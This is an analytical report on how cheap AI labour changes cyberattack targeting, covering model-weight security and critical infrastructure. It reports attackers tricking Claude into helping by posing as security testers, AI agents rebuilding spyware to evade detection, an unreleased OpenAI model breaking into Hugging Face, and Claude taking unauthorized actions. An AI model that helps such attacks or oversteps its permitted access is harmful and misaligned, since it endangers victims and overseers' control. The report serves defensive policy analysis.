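The Chinese state group chose targets for their intelligence value, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its staff persuaded Claude to help by pretending to be security testers. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. At that ratio, one person could supervise roughly 25 to 30 such jobs at once. But Claude reported passwords that did not work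 and presented public information as discoveries, so people had to check its claims.

Some outside researchers doubted that AI agents could do what Anthropic described. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* adds that a few successes among dozens of targets hardly fit Anthropic's account. The AI Security Institute's results in 2026 have since undercut the doubts about ability. Still, if "a handful" means five, the attacks succeeded against only about one target in six, and the others withstood a well-funded group that had specifically targeted them. Because the AI worked on several targets in parallel, the group did not have to give up on a hard one to attack an easier one.

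A French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into a third of the 42 targets. For a month, the campaign ran on stolen access keys to AI services, so other people paid for the computing. The hacker used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, which many websites run on. The attack worked on at least four sites, and installing updates promptly would not have protected them. The other 28 targets may have had better defences, or the hacker may have run out of time before Anthropic intervened.

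Attackers who wanted particular victims sometimes changed their method instead of their target. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine and its defence. To reach some of the people they wanted, the attackers broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and tried to infect the devices of guests who connected. When security products detected the spyware, AI agents rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Criminologists would call this displacement to another method, and weaker defences elsewhere would not have prevented it.

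A Russian-speaking criminal also attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, finding one method that worked and repeating it on all of them with small changes. The aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen routes to it failed, and when one did, the attacker tried another route instead of switching to a different goal. This is the clearest example of a well-defended target in these reports, though Anthropic is describing its own defences.

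Being safer than others helped victims even less when attackers targeted their suppliers. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, broke into one online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Thousands of organisations lost data in an attack on another provider they used. In the smaller theft, AI agents did nearly all the work, and customers' own defences were of little use because the provider already held their data.

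Anthropic says that AI cuts attackers' costs but leaves their potential gains largely unchanged, which "makes previously marginal targets viable". This is the drop in the profit threshold c / G described earlier. The claim follows from the lower costs, but the reports include no count of small victims. Many of the victims they describe, such as an airline and a technology provider with millions of payment card records, would have attracted criminals anyway.

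In most of these campaigns, people still chose the targets, checked the results and made money from them. An attacker with enough computing power to attack a thousand targets may therefore choose only forty.

### Why surveys do not settle the question

Surveys of victims seem to offer a larger sample. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported in October 2026 that criminals had used AI in attacks on 84% of surveyed victims, and that 44% said attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems. The 84% figure comes from the *2026 Ransomware Risk Report*. Semperis (2025), a security company, produced the 2025 report of that name after surveying nearly 1,500 organisations.

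The headline presents a share of victims as a share of attacks. The two can differ widely if victims are counted after just one attack with AI. For example, if each victim suffered three attacks and AI played a part in a random 46% of all attacks, about 84% of victims would have suffered at least one attack with AI.

Victims also have little way of knowing whether an attacker used AI. Baciu could examine the traces of the schools attack but not the attacker's machine, and could not tell which model was involved or whether a person was copying commands back and forth. A manager answering a questionnaire usually knows less. Someone who expects AI may think it wrote any well-written phishing email.

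Proofpoint's survey, the *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report*, found that 65% of victims thought AI had made the attack more effective. In the same survey, 54% had paid a ransom, compared with about a fifth of Coveware's cases. The gap suggests that surveys reach different victims than the companies that handle extortion do, or count them differently.

Even a perfect measure of the share of attacks that involve AI would not answer the question, because it would count an email that a chatbot translated the same as an intrusion that an agent ran. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) has firmer figures on what attackers use AI for. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3% had used AI for attack tools such as malware. This figure does not show whom they attacked.

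An earlier figure, "80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", had worse problems. It appeared in the subtitle of *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells cybersecurity products. The paper attributed 80.83% of recorded attacks to gangs that used AI, but a gang could use AI for one purpose and carry out most of its attacks without it, so the figure doesn't show what share of attacks used AI.

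Security researchers also criticized the evidence. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Kevin Beaumont said that the paper described almost every major gang as using AI without evidence, and that many gangs he monitored did not. He also objected that it called the Emotet malware AI-driven, when he said Emotet had been gone for years. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in November 2025. Siegel said an updated version was coming and that its main points were that AI use was growing and needed measuring. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* also reported that a revision was in progress, but none seems to have appeared by December 2026, so the 80% figure is unsupported.

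Casework is more useful for finding out which defences victims lacked. Sophos (2026) found that multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, was missing where it mattered in 59% of 661 cases it handled. Among survey respondents whose attackers had used stolen logins, 97% had multi-factor login somewhere. A company could therefore match its peers on a checklist and still lack multi-factor login on the system the attacker tried. But Sophos did not compare these victims with similar companies that escaped. If those companies had such gaps just as often, the gaps would not explain who was hit.

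### The attempts that nobody counted

Most of this evidence leaves out failed attempts. A company that blocks a break-in may see only a few wrong passwords in its records. It cannot tell whether an AI agent, an ordinary program or a forgetful employee entered them, and it has no reason to call an investigator. AWS learned about failures in the FortiGate campaign only because the attacker kept notes on an open server. More careful attackers would leave less evidence, and they may do better against hard targets.

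Anthropic also sees failed attacks, but only by attackers who use Claude and get noticed. It says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Criminals who run downloaded models on their own machines do not appear in its reports. Security companies also tend to publish the attacks that show why customers need their services.

Without records of failed attempts, it can be hard to tell whether an attacker skipped careful firms or tried them and failed. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 firms are ordinary, with a 20% chance that an attempt succeeds, and 500 are careful, with a 1% chance. An attacker who tries each firm once breaks into about 100 ordinary firms and five careful ones. If he skipped the careful firms, he would still break into about 100 ordinary ones. If investigators study 14 of the 105 victims at random, there is a 48% chance that none is a careful firm. The attacker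 would then seem to have skipped the careful firms even though he tried them all.

A careful firm among the victims doesn't prove that attackers now try everyone, because the attacker may have wanted that firm in particular or come in through its supplier.

AI companies could fill part of this gap, because their records can include attempts that failed. Anthropic published the numbers of targets and known victims for the French-speaking hacker. If it did the same for every campaign it stopped, and recorded what blocked the attacker at each of the other targets, researchers could compare the victims' defences with those of the organisations that held out.

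## Protecting the weights of advanced AI models

The AI companies that could publish such records are targets too. Their most valuable property is the files containing their model weights, the numbers a model learned during training. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explain that stealing the weights gives a thief a leading model without the enormous amounts of computing, data and expertise needed to make one. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model for about half a cent per 750 words, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

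A laboratory cannot take back a stolen copy of its weights the way a company can restore its files after a ransomware attack, so a single successful theft gives the attacker lasting access to the model.

### A prize worth many failures

Suppose a set of weights is worth $200 million to a government, about what Gemini Ultra cost to train. If each attempt to steal them had a 5% chance of success, as against the careful firm, the government could spend $10 million per attempt and break even on average. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, enough for 40 to 80 such attempts. So even before AI, it was hard for a laboratory to meet the rule that a break-in must cost more than it earns. If AI cut the cost of an attempt to $1 million, the laboratory would have to cut the chance of success below 0.5% to make attacks unprofitable.

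These costs are hypothetical, and a government's may be lower. Analysts often judge an attack by the cost of developing it from scratch, but RAND points out that states reuse tools they have already paid for, so each additional operation costs them much less.

Limits on how many attacks a group can run hardly protect a laboratory either. RAND's definition of leading state hacking groups includes some that can run more than 100 operations a year, and only a few laboratories have models worth that effort. If there were ten, a group could attack each of them ten times a year. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, each laboratory would face a 40% risk of theft that year, and the chance that at least one lost its weights would be over 99%.

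A laboratory has to prevent the theft of its weights, because it can't make up for weak defences by recovering quickly afterwards. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, an attacker gives up if the defender finds flaws and repairs damage fast enough, because each repair ends the attacker's gains. But no repair ends the gains from copied weights, so the repair rate is in effect zero, and no rate of finding flaws can satisfy the model's condition for deterrence.

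### What a thief would accept instead

Stealing weights also gains a thief only the model's advantage over the best one they could download. The AI Security Institute estimated that downloadable models were four to seven months behind in hacking, which suggests that an ordinary extortionist has little reason to steal weights from a laboratory. A government competing for the strongest AI might spend a lot to gain those months.

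Another substitute is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The resulting model imitates some of what the original can do, but the developer never gets the original's weights. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies say the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They say the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used resellers called "transfer stations" to get around restrictions on Chinese customers. According to the agencies, this greatly shortened the companies' development times and reduced their costs.

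This is good evidence that developers use an easier route when one is available, although it can't show that they would otherwise have tried theft. The advisory is less convincing on how much the companies gained. It infers that distillation is the core of their strategy from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these are evidence of effort and don't measure how much the companies' models improved. Some of the advisory's dates are also imprecise. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

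The companies distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models rather than stopping at one, and tried to take the best features of each. Moonshot, for example, used GPT-4o for one of its Kimi models and Claude Fable 5 for the next. When a laboratory blocked one path, the companies' software switched automatically to another. A laboratory with better detection than its rivals might lose less, but the companies could still learn from the others.

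The agencies recommend that laboratories share what they detect and subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers. The second measure resembles LoJack, because a distiller who can't tell which answers are bad gets less value from all of them. The advisory says the distilling companies already test answers for signs of such tampering.

Blocking distillation could also push developers towards stealing weights. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argues that the case for protecting weights gets stronger as distillation gets harder. RAND lists distillation among 38 ways to steal or mimic a model and says that strong defences against one kind of attack don't compensate for weak defences against another.

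### The weakest laboratory

If a thief will accept any of several comparable models, a laboratory can protect itself by being harder to rob than the others, but the world gains little from that. Suppose three laboratories have equally useful models. The table gives the chance that a determined thief would succeed at each one after trying for a year.

| Chance of success at each laboratory | Thief tries only the easiest | Thief tries all three |
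|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5% and 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 0%, 5% and 20% | 20% | 24% |
| 1%, 5% and 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 1%, 1% and 1% | 1% | 3% |

Perfect security at the best laboratory barely changes the chance that somebody steals a model, while bringing the worst laboratory up to the level of the second cuts it by more than half. But if the worst laboratory considers only its own losses, it has the least reason to pay for the improvement, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company.

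### Security defined by the attacker

RAND defines a laboratory's security level by the attacker the laboratory should be able to stop, so the level doesn't depend on what other laboratories do. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, sorted hacking operations into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for defending against each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers |
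|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multi-factor login | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without easily copying them | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
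| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection | 8 |

The number of security layers doubles at each step from SL3 to SL5. Lohn's model supports this, since a few more independent layers can offset an enormous rise in attempted attacks.

The limit on how fast data can leave makes the weights slow to steal because they are so large. If they fill a terabyte and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, copying them takes more than 11 days. Defenders have that long to notice, and an AI agent can't shorten it by working faster. Some of RAND's experts called this measure extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt normal work.

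An attacker needs only one route to the weights, so a forgotten second copy can make all the other protections useless. This weakest-link rule applies in full to a laboratory whose attackers study it closely, though Florêncio and Herley thought it rarely applied to ordinary internet users.

RAND stresses that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a set of compliance rules. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

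Others have since worked to close that gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, who are writing a technical plan and a standard for SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The programme would let the United States protect models from the most capable states, without requiring it to do so for every model.

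A later RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI training work better. These insights are in documents, messages and employees' memories, so they are much harder to secure than weights. A rival that steals them still has to pay for the training, but the insights help with every later model.

### Known leaks and unknown thefts

RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online after Meta had shared them with researchers. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a model it had given to early customers had leaked. Both leaks came through people with permission to use the model, so stronger defences against hackers would not have helped.

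No public report seems to confirm a theft of weights from a leading closed laboratory. That is weak reassurance, because RAND's experts said that victims never disclosed the vast majority of the advanced state attacks the experts knew about. Criminals have tried to reach unreleased models, as the attack on about thirty AI companies showed, though gaining access to a model is different from copying its weights.

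A laboratory also has to consider its own AI systems as possible intruders. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An AI agent that writes code inside a laboratory may have more access than many employees. Anthropic's current safety policy accordingly includes AI systems among the insiders whose behaviour the company plans to monitor.

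### Weaker attackers with stronger tools

RAND's security levels depend on what each class of attacker can do, and AI is changing those capabilities. Nevo and colleagues identified eight attack methods that were probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states. They warned that these estimates were for 2024 and might change substantially. SL3 still means security that stops crime syndicates, but the measures that achieved it in 2024 may no longer be enough.

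AI will probably help weaker attackers most with the digital part of a theft, such as finding unknown flaws in software, stealing logins and moving through a network. A model can now get through the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, which simulates this kind of work, for a median of $168. A crime syndicate with that ability would have part of a state's skill at a similar price.

Other methods on RAND's list include bribing an employee, placing a spy among job applicants, tampering with hardware before delivery and picking up signals that equipment gives off. AI can help choose whom to approach and write the message, but somebody still has to take the risk in person. A syndicate with AI would therefore hack like a state but carry out these other methods like an ordinary gang. One successful method is enough to steal the weights, so a laboratory that prepared only for an ordinary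 gang could still lose them through a software attack.

Murray and colleagues use RAND's attacker classes in scenarios that model how AI widens the choice of targets for crime syndicates running ransomware and for state groups disrupting infrastructure. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about protecting weights. AI also helps states, so a laboratory at SL4 faces stronger state attackers as well as stronger criminals.

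Unlike most firms, laboratories can use their newest model to search their own systems for flaws before any outsider has access to it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. Laboratories lose the advantage of early access if someone steals the model.

### What the laboratories have promised

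Anthropic began with an absolute standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what Anthropic will do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

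Anthropic promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, whatever its rivals do, for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3, which covers insiders. Since May 2025, ASL-3 has excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained this change by saying that the danger from these models comes from many people getting unguarded access, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft.

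Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace rare weapons experts or fully automate AI research, but it does not promise to reach that level on its own. It does promise to carry out ambitious security research projects once AI can automate AI research, and to publish their status. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the old policy presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments.

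Some of Anthropic's other promises openly depend on its competitors. If it clearly leads the field with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay further work until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches or exceeds them. If one competitor adopts a better measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but may not delay.

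OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out releasing a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards for a "Critical" one even during development. But OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". If that means more protective than the rival's, the adjusted standard would depend partly on being safer than a competitor.

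*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also calls for OpenAI to say which attackers it plans to withstand, as RAND's levels would require, and to plan for the option of SL5. OpenAI is now revising the framework, and has isolated its riskier research from the internet and from its other networks, so that a single breach should not give access to either. It designed these barriers mainly to contain its models, but they should also make it harder for a thief to get weights out.

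Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in February 2025, recommended security levels for different model capabilities. It said that some protections do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that the company's own adoption might depend on what others did.

All three laboratories therefore allow their standards to change in response to what rivals do, although Anthropic keeps a minimum standard for weapons risks and OpenAI allows such changes only under certain conditions.

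### Whether a laboratory should wait for its rivals

Anthropic defends its change on the grounds that society's risk depends on all developers together. If careful laboratories stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would "set the pace", and the careful ones would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. The example of three laboratories supports part of this argument, because a laboratory that made itself impossible to rob, at great expense, would reduce the chance of a theft somewhere only from 25% to 24%.

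But that example assumes that the three models are equally useful to a thief. If one laboratory has a much stronger model, a thief can't get the same ability elsewhere, so whether it is stolen depends on that laboratory's own security. Anthropic recognises this in its promise to act more strictly when it is in the lead. But the promise applies only when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

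Laboratories would also have to know how well their rivals protect themselves, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. Much of security works only if it stays secret. And if each laboratory will reach SL4 only when the others do, all of them may stay below it, much as Italy's banks could all end up without guards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's clause was a sign that a race to the bottom was "speeding up".

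Anthropic would prefer that outside bodies judge the safety of every leading developer. It says companies in such a system would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights, though they would still have to guard against anyone outside it. Companies could then rely on a common standard instead of guessing how safe their rivals are, but no such system exists yet.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that good practice will spread by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. This should work better for practices that outsiders can see, since a job applicant can read a published safety report but can't easily check who can copy a file of weights.

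In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay, in a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces. Earlier in the year, after Claude took unauthorised actions, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

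The six-week delay is a counterexample to the idea that a laboratory will improve security only when its rivals do. Six weeks is a large part of a lead that Amodei puts at a few months over American rivals and rarely more than 6 to 12 months over Chinese ones. One reader suspected that the company might have reached a natural gap between training runs, and outsiders can't rule that out. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. That argument is mainly about alignment. How much the delay helps security depends on what Anthropic fixes during it. Six weeks is enough to remove unnecessary access and close known gaps, but RAND says that some of the measures for SL5, which include rethinking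 how companies build data centres, may take years.

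## Protecting power, water and other critical infrastructure

A laboratory can't undo the theft of its model weights, but a power company can usually restore the supply after an attack. During the outage, though, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in how well the company defended itself. Power, water, health care and finance are critical infrastructure because their failure harms a whole society. When one operator's defences send an attacker elsewhere, the operator benefits, but whether the country does too depends on what the attacker wants.

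### Extortionists, states and saboteurs

An extortionist wants a ransom and doesn't mind who pays it. Hospitals and utilities may attract him because every hour of disruption does them serious harm, which raises his gain G. Attacking them may also bring the police after him, which raises his cost c. If one hospital is too much trouble and his time is limited, he will attack someone else. That helps the country if he moves on to a furniture shop, but not if he moves on to another hospital.

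A state preparing for a crisis wants access that it can keep and use later. In February 2024, American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water operators, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. They judged that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a conflict with the United States. In July 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies from twelve countries urged infrastructure operators to improve their defences against Russian intelligence services, according to *Cyber security* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

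Hardening a utility does little to send this kind of attacker elsewhere, because access to a second utility is still worth having after breaking into the first. The state can keep trying for years and doesn't need to make money from the access. If a utility's own network is too hard to break into, the state may get in through a supplier's. Unlike stolen model weights, though, this access loses its value once defenders find and close it. Majumdar and Chavan's condition for deterrence can therefore apply here if defenders notice the intruder, which can take a long time, as it did for Volt Typhoon's victims.

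A saboteur wants the damage itself. The person who wrote BrickerBot, a program that appeared in 2017, claimed to have permanently disabled more than 10 million internet-connected devices. He made no money from it and said he wanted to stop criminals from using the devices. A saboteur who wants to hurt a country may be satisfied with any power cut, so he will move from a well-defended operator to a badly defended one, and the country will suffer about as much. A saboteur with a grudge against a particular operator will not switch to another target.

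AI makes less profitable victims worth attacking for extortionists, lets states manage more break-ins with the same staff, and gives saboteurs skills they lack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the NCSC said in July 2026 that attackers were already using AI to find flaws and survey targets, and that some work that once took weeks could now take minutes.

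### When diversion spares the operator but not the country

Infrastructure operators depend on one another, so an operator that avoids an attack can still be disrupted when another is hit. In 2024 a ransomware gang attacked Synnovis, which does blood tests and other laboratory work for London hospitals. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) reports that the attack had led two hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures by late September. Better defences on the trusts' own computers would not have kept the laboratory running.

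Suppose a hospital has a 2% yearly chance of a serious attack on its own network and depends on ten suppliers that each have a 5% chance. If these risks are independent, the yearly chance that at least one of these attacks disrupts the hospital is about 41%. Perfect security on its own network would lower that only to 40%. If the attackers it turned away then targeted its suppliers, raising each supplier's risk from 5% to 5.5%, the hospital's total risk would rise to 43%.

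An attack through a shared supplier can also reach many organisations at once. In June 2017, NotPetya spread through accounting software popular in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware but was sabotage, since its makers had included no way to unlock the files. Being more careful than others about passwords or suspicious emails did not protect victims when the attack came through software they trusted.

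The Home Office also cites a scenario from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies in which an attack cuts power across the South East of England. The estimated loss of production is £7.2 billion to £53.6 billion, with a central figure of £18.1 billion. The scenario is a deliberately bad case and isn't specific to ransomware, but it shows that an operator can have much less incentive to prevent an attack than society does. If the electricity distributor would itself lose £200 million, cutting the chance of such an attack by one percentage point is worth £2 million to the company and about £181 million to the country.

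### Why the predicted mass attacks had not come

Utilities and factories use small industrial computers to open valves, run pumps and switch circuits, and their owners have connected many of these to the internet. Researchers warned for nearly a decade that criminals would attack them in bulk. In 2020 Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, asked why this had not happened. (A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is one of these computers. Mirai was a program that took over hundreds of thousands of webcams and routers in 2016.)

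Defences were not the reason. About 100,000 industrial devices were visible online, and most of the common industrial protocols don't check who is sending a command, so anyone who could reach a device could operate it. Dodson and colleagues used the records of two search engines that scan the internet, Shodan and Censys, to follow more than 10,000 devices between December 2015 and March 2020. Over 60% stayed at the same internet address for years, so an attacker would have had plenty of time to study them. Owners rarely installed updates or replaced the devices:

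| Maker and type of device | Received at least one update | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens industrial controllers | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Allen-Bradley industrial controllers | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Tridium building controllers | 22.3% | 5.7% |

The researchers then looked for attackers. A security company, SecuriOT, gave them a year of records from 120 decoy devices in 22 countries. Out of 80,000 interactions, about 1,000 tried to change how a device behaved. Nine of those used an industrial protocol, and the rest were versions of Mirai attacking decoy routers. The researchers also searched 70 million posts on hacking forums and found fewer than 30 relevant discussions. They also checked about 150,000 internet addresses a day where Mirai was active. Fewer than 1% also had an industrial device, and the infected machines there were probably routers that shared the address.

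These methods are good at finding mass attacks but poor at finding targeted ones, because a state that wants to black out one city has no reason to touch a decoy in another country. The researchers also discarded posts in Russian, though many ransomware criminals speak Russian. But the three results agree, and together they are good evidence that ordinary criminals had little interest in these devices.

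Dodson and colleagues explain criminals' lack of interest by the work an attack required, its uncertain reward and the risk of prosecution. Dozens of companies make industrial devices, each with its own hardware and software, so an attack written for one family might work on a few thousand machines, while the world had 1.5 billion desktop computers. Writing it would take months of specialist work and thousands of dollars in test equipment. The devices hold little data that an owner would pay to recover, and a factory could treat a locked controller as broken and replace it. Each device is also part of a different physical system, so a criminal who wanted to use it quietly for something else could not predict what his program would disturb. Governments had also shown more interest in prosecuting attacks on industry than ordinary computer crime.

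Criminals who wanted money from an industrial company had an easier way to stop production. They could lock its ordinary Windows computers, as a ransomware gang did at the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro.

### What cheap AI labour changes

Like the little-used Chrome add-ons that Carlini and colleagues studied, the industrial devices were safe because they had too few users to cover the cost of building an attack. Suppose 5,000 devices of one family are online, an attack takes $200,000 of expert time and $5,000 of equipment, and the attacker can extract an average of $10 per device. He would spend $205,000 to get $50,000. If AI cuts the expert time to $2,000, he spends $7,000 and makes $43,000 in profit. He could then do the same to the next maker's devices. But if he can extract only $1 per device, he still loses $2,000.

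AI weakens the protection provided by the variety of devices much more than the protection provided by the difficulty of making money from attacking them. An AI system can read the manual for an obscure controller as easily as the manual for a common one, but it can't make the owner of a cheap, replaceable device pay a ransom.

A saboteur doesn't need to make money, so most of the remaining obstacles are practical. Anyone who valued a mass failure at $1 million would have found it worth spending $205,000 on an attack even before AI. Nobody seems to have tried, which suggests that few such people had the skill, the money and the desire at once, and AI supplies the skill. A saboteur still has to understand the particular plant to cause more than a brief stoppage. AI may help with that too, since Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed the AI Security Institute's undefended simulation of an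 industrial attack.

Industrial devices are also becoming easier to attack in bulk. Dodson and colleagues expected manufacturers to move to shared software and ordinary operating systems such as Linux. One product, CODESYS, already ran on at least 360 types of device from several large makers, so a flaw in it could expose many more machines than a flaw in any one maker's design. The researchers also expected attackers to turn to industrial devices if home devices became more secure or too many criminals competed for them.

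### Shared systems and attackers who hardly count the cost

A system that many operators share can afford better defences than any of them could alone, but a successful attack on it reaches them all. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse this trade-off for financial companies whose AI agents all run on the same underlying model. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve system, writing in a personal capacity. In the case that worries them most, the attacker's prize grows with the number of users while his cost stays the same. In this report's notation, if N operators share a system and disrupting each one is worth g to the attacker, an attempt pays when

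p × g × N > c

If an attacker gains $50,000 per user (g) and each attempt costs $100,000 with a 1% chance of success, a shared system is worth attacking once it has more than 200 users. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000 per attempt, the system is worth attacking once it has more than two users.

The owners of a shared system can deter most attackers by making attacks very expensive, but a few attackers hardly care what an attempt costs. According to Nagaraj and Lee, the danger lies in the extreme cases, whatever the mix of attackers. Suppose 1,000 groups might attack a shared system and its owners raise the cost of an attempt to $10 million. If 990 groups give up and ten governments each try once with a 1% chance of success, the chance of a break-in is still 9.6%. Raising the cost further doesn't reduce that risk if the governments are willing to pay, but cutting each attempt's chance of success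 to 0.5% lowers it to 4.9%.

Nagaraj and Lee also describe displacement within a single target. In their model, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort responds to better detection by concentrating on irreversible harm. They conclude that only prevention works against such harm, and that removing a dangerous capability is best because this protects against any future attacker. For a water company, this might mean a mechanical valve that keeps pressure within safe limits whatever commands the software sends.

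Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion follows partly from their assumption that no review can stop an irreversible action in time. Their numbers are illustrative, and power and water differ from finance. Some serious utility failures, such as a pump stopping, are reversible, and fast detection and manual controls still help with those. The argument is strongest for equipment that takes months to replace and for harm to people.

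### Minimum standards and help for small operators

A saboteur who would accept any outage will choose the weakest operator. A minimum standard raises that operator's defences, whereas a ranking rewards an operator merely for being better than a bad one. Nagaraj and Lee make a similar case for regulation. In their model, each organisation spends too little on prevention because it ignores the harm that spreads to others, and the shortfall grows the further the harm can spread.

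Britain is extending its rules to some of the links between operators. According to Bird & Bird's *UK Government Cyber Action Plan*, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which reached its second reading in Parliament in early 2026, would cover "critical suppliers", data centres, companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and services that control electricity demand. New rules take time to reach operators, though. Osborne Clarke reports that the European Commission has referred four countries to the Court of Justice for failing to write NIS2, the EU directive on the security of important sectors, into national law.

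A standard alone may be too demanding for a small operator. Dodson and colleagues found that manufacturers usually advised keeping industrial devices off the internet or putting them behind security equipment. That equipment can cost as much as the device, a secure link generally needs two pieces of it, and both need maintenance. Small operators saw few attacks, so ignoring the advice could be reasonable. Many devices also ship with their industrial connection open. Requiring manufacturers to close it by default would protect operators who never read the guidance, at little cost to them.

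### The Cyber Shield

The British government also plans to provide some of the defence itself. In July 2026 the NCSC published plans for a "Cyber Shield", a national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Some agents would act as attackers and others as defenders, and the plans include automatic scanning of networks across the country, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks*. The director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, wants the system working within five years and covering energy, water, health care, transport and finance, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The government has allocated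 £60 million to it.

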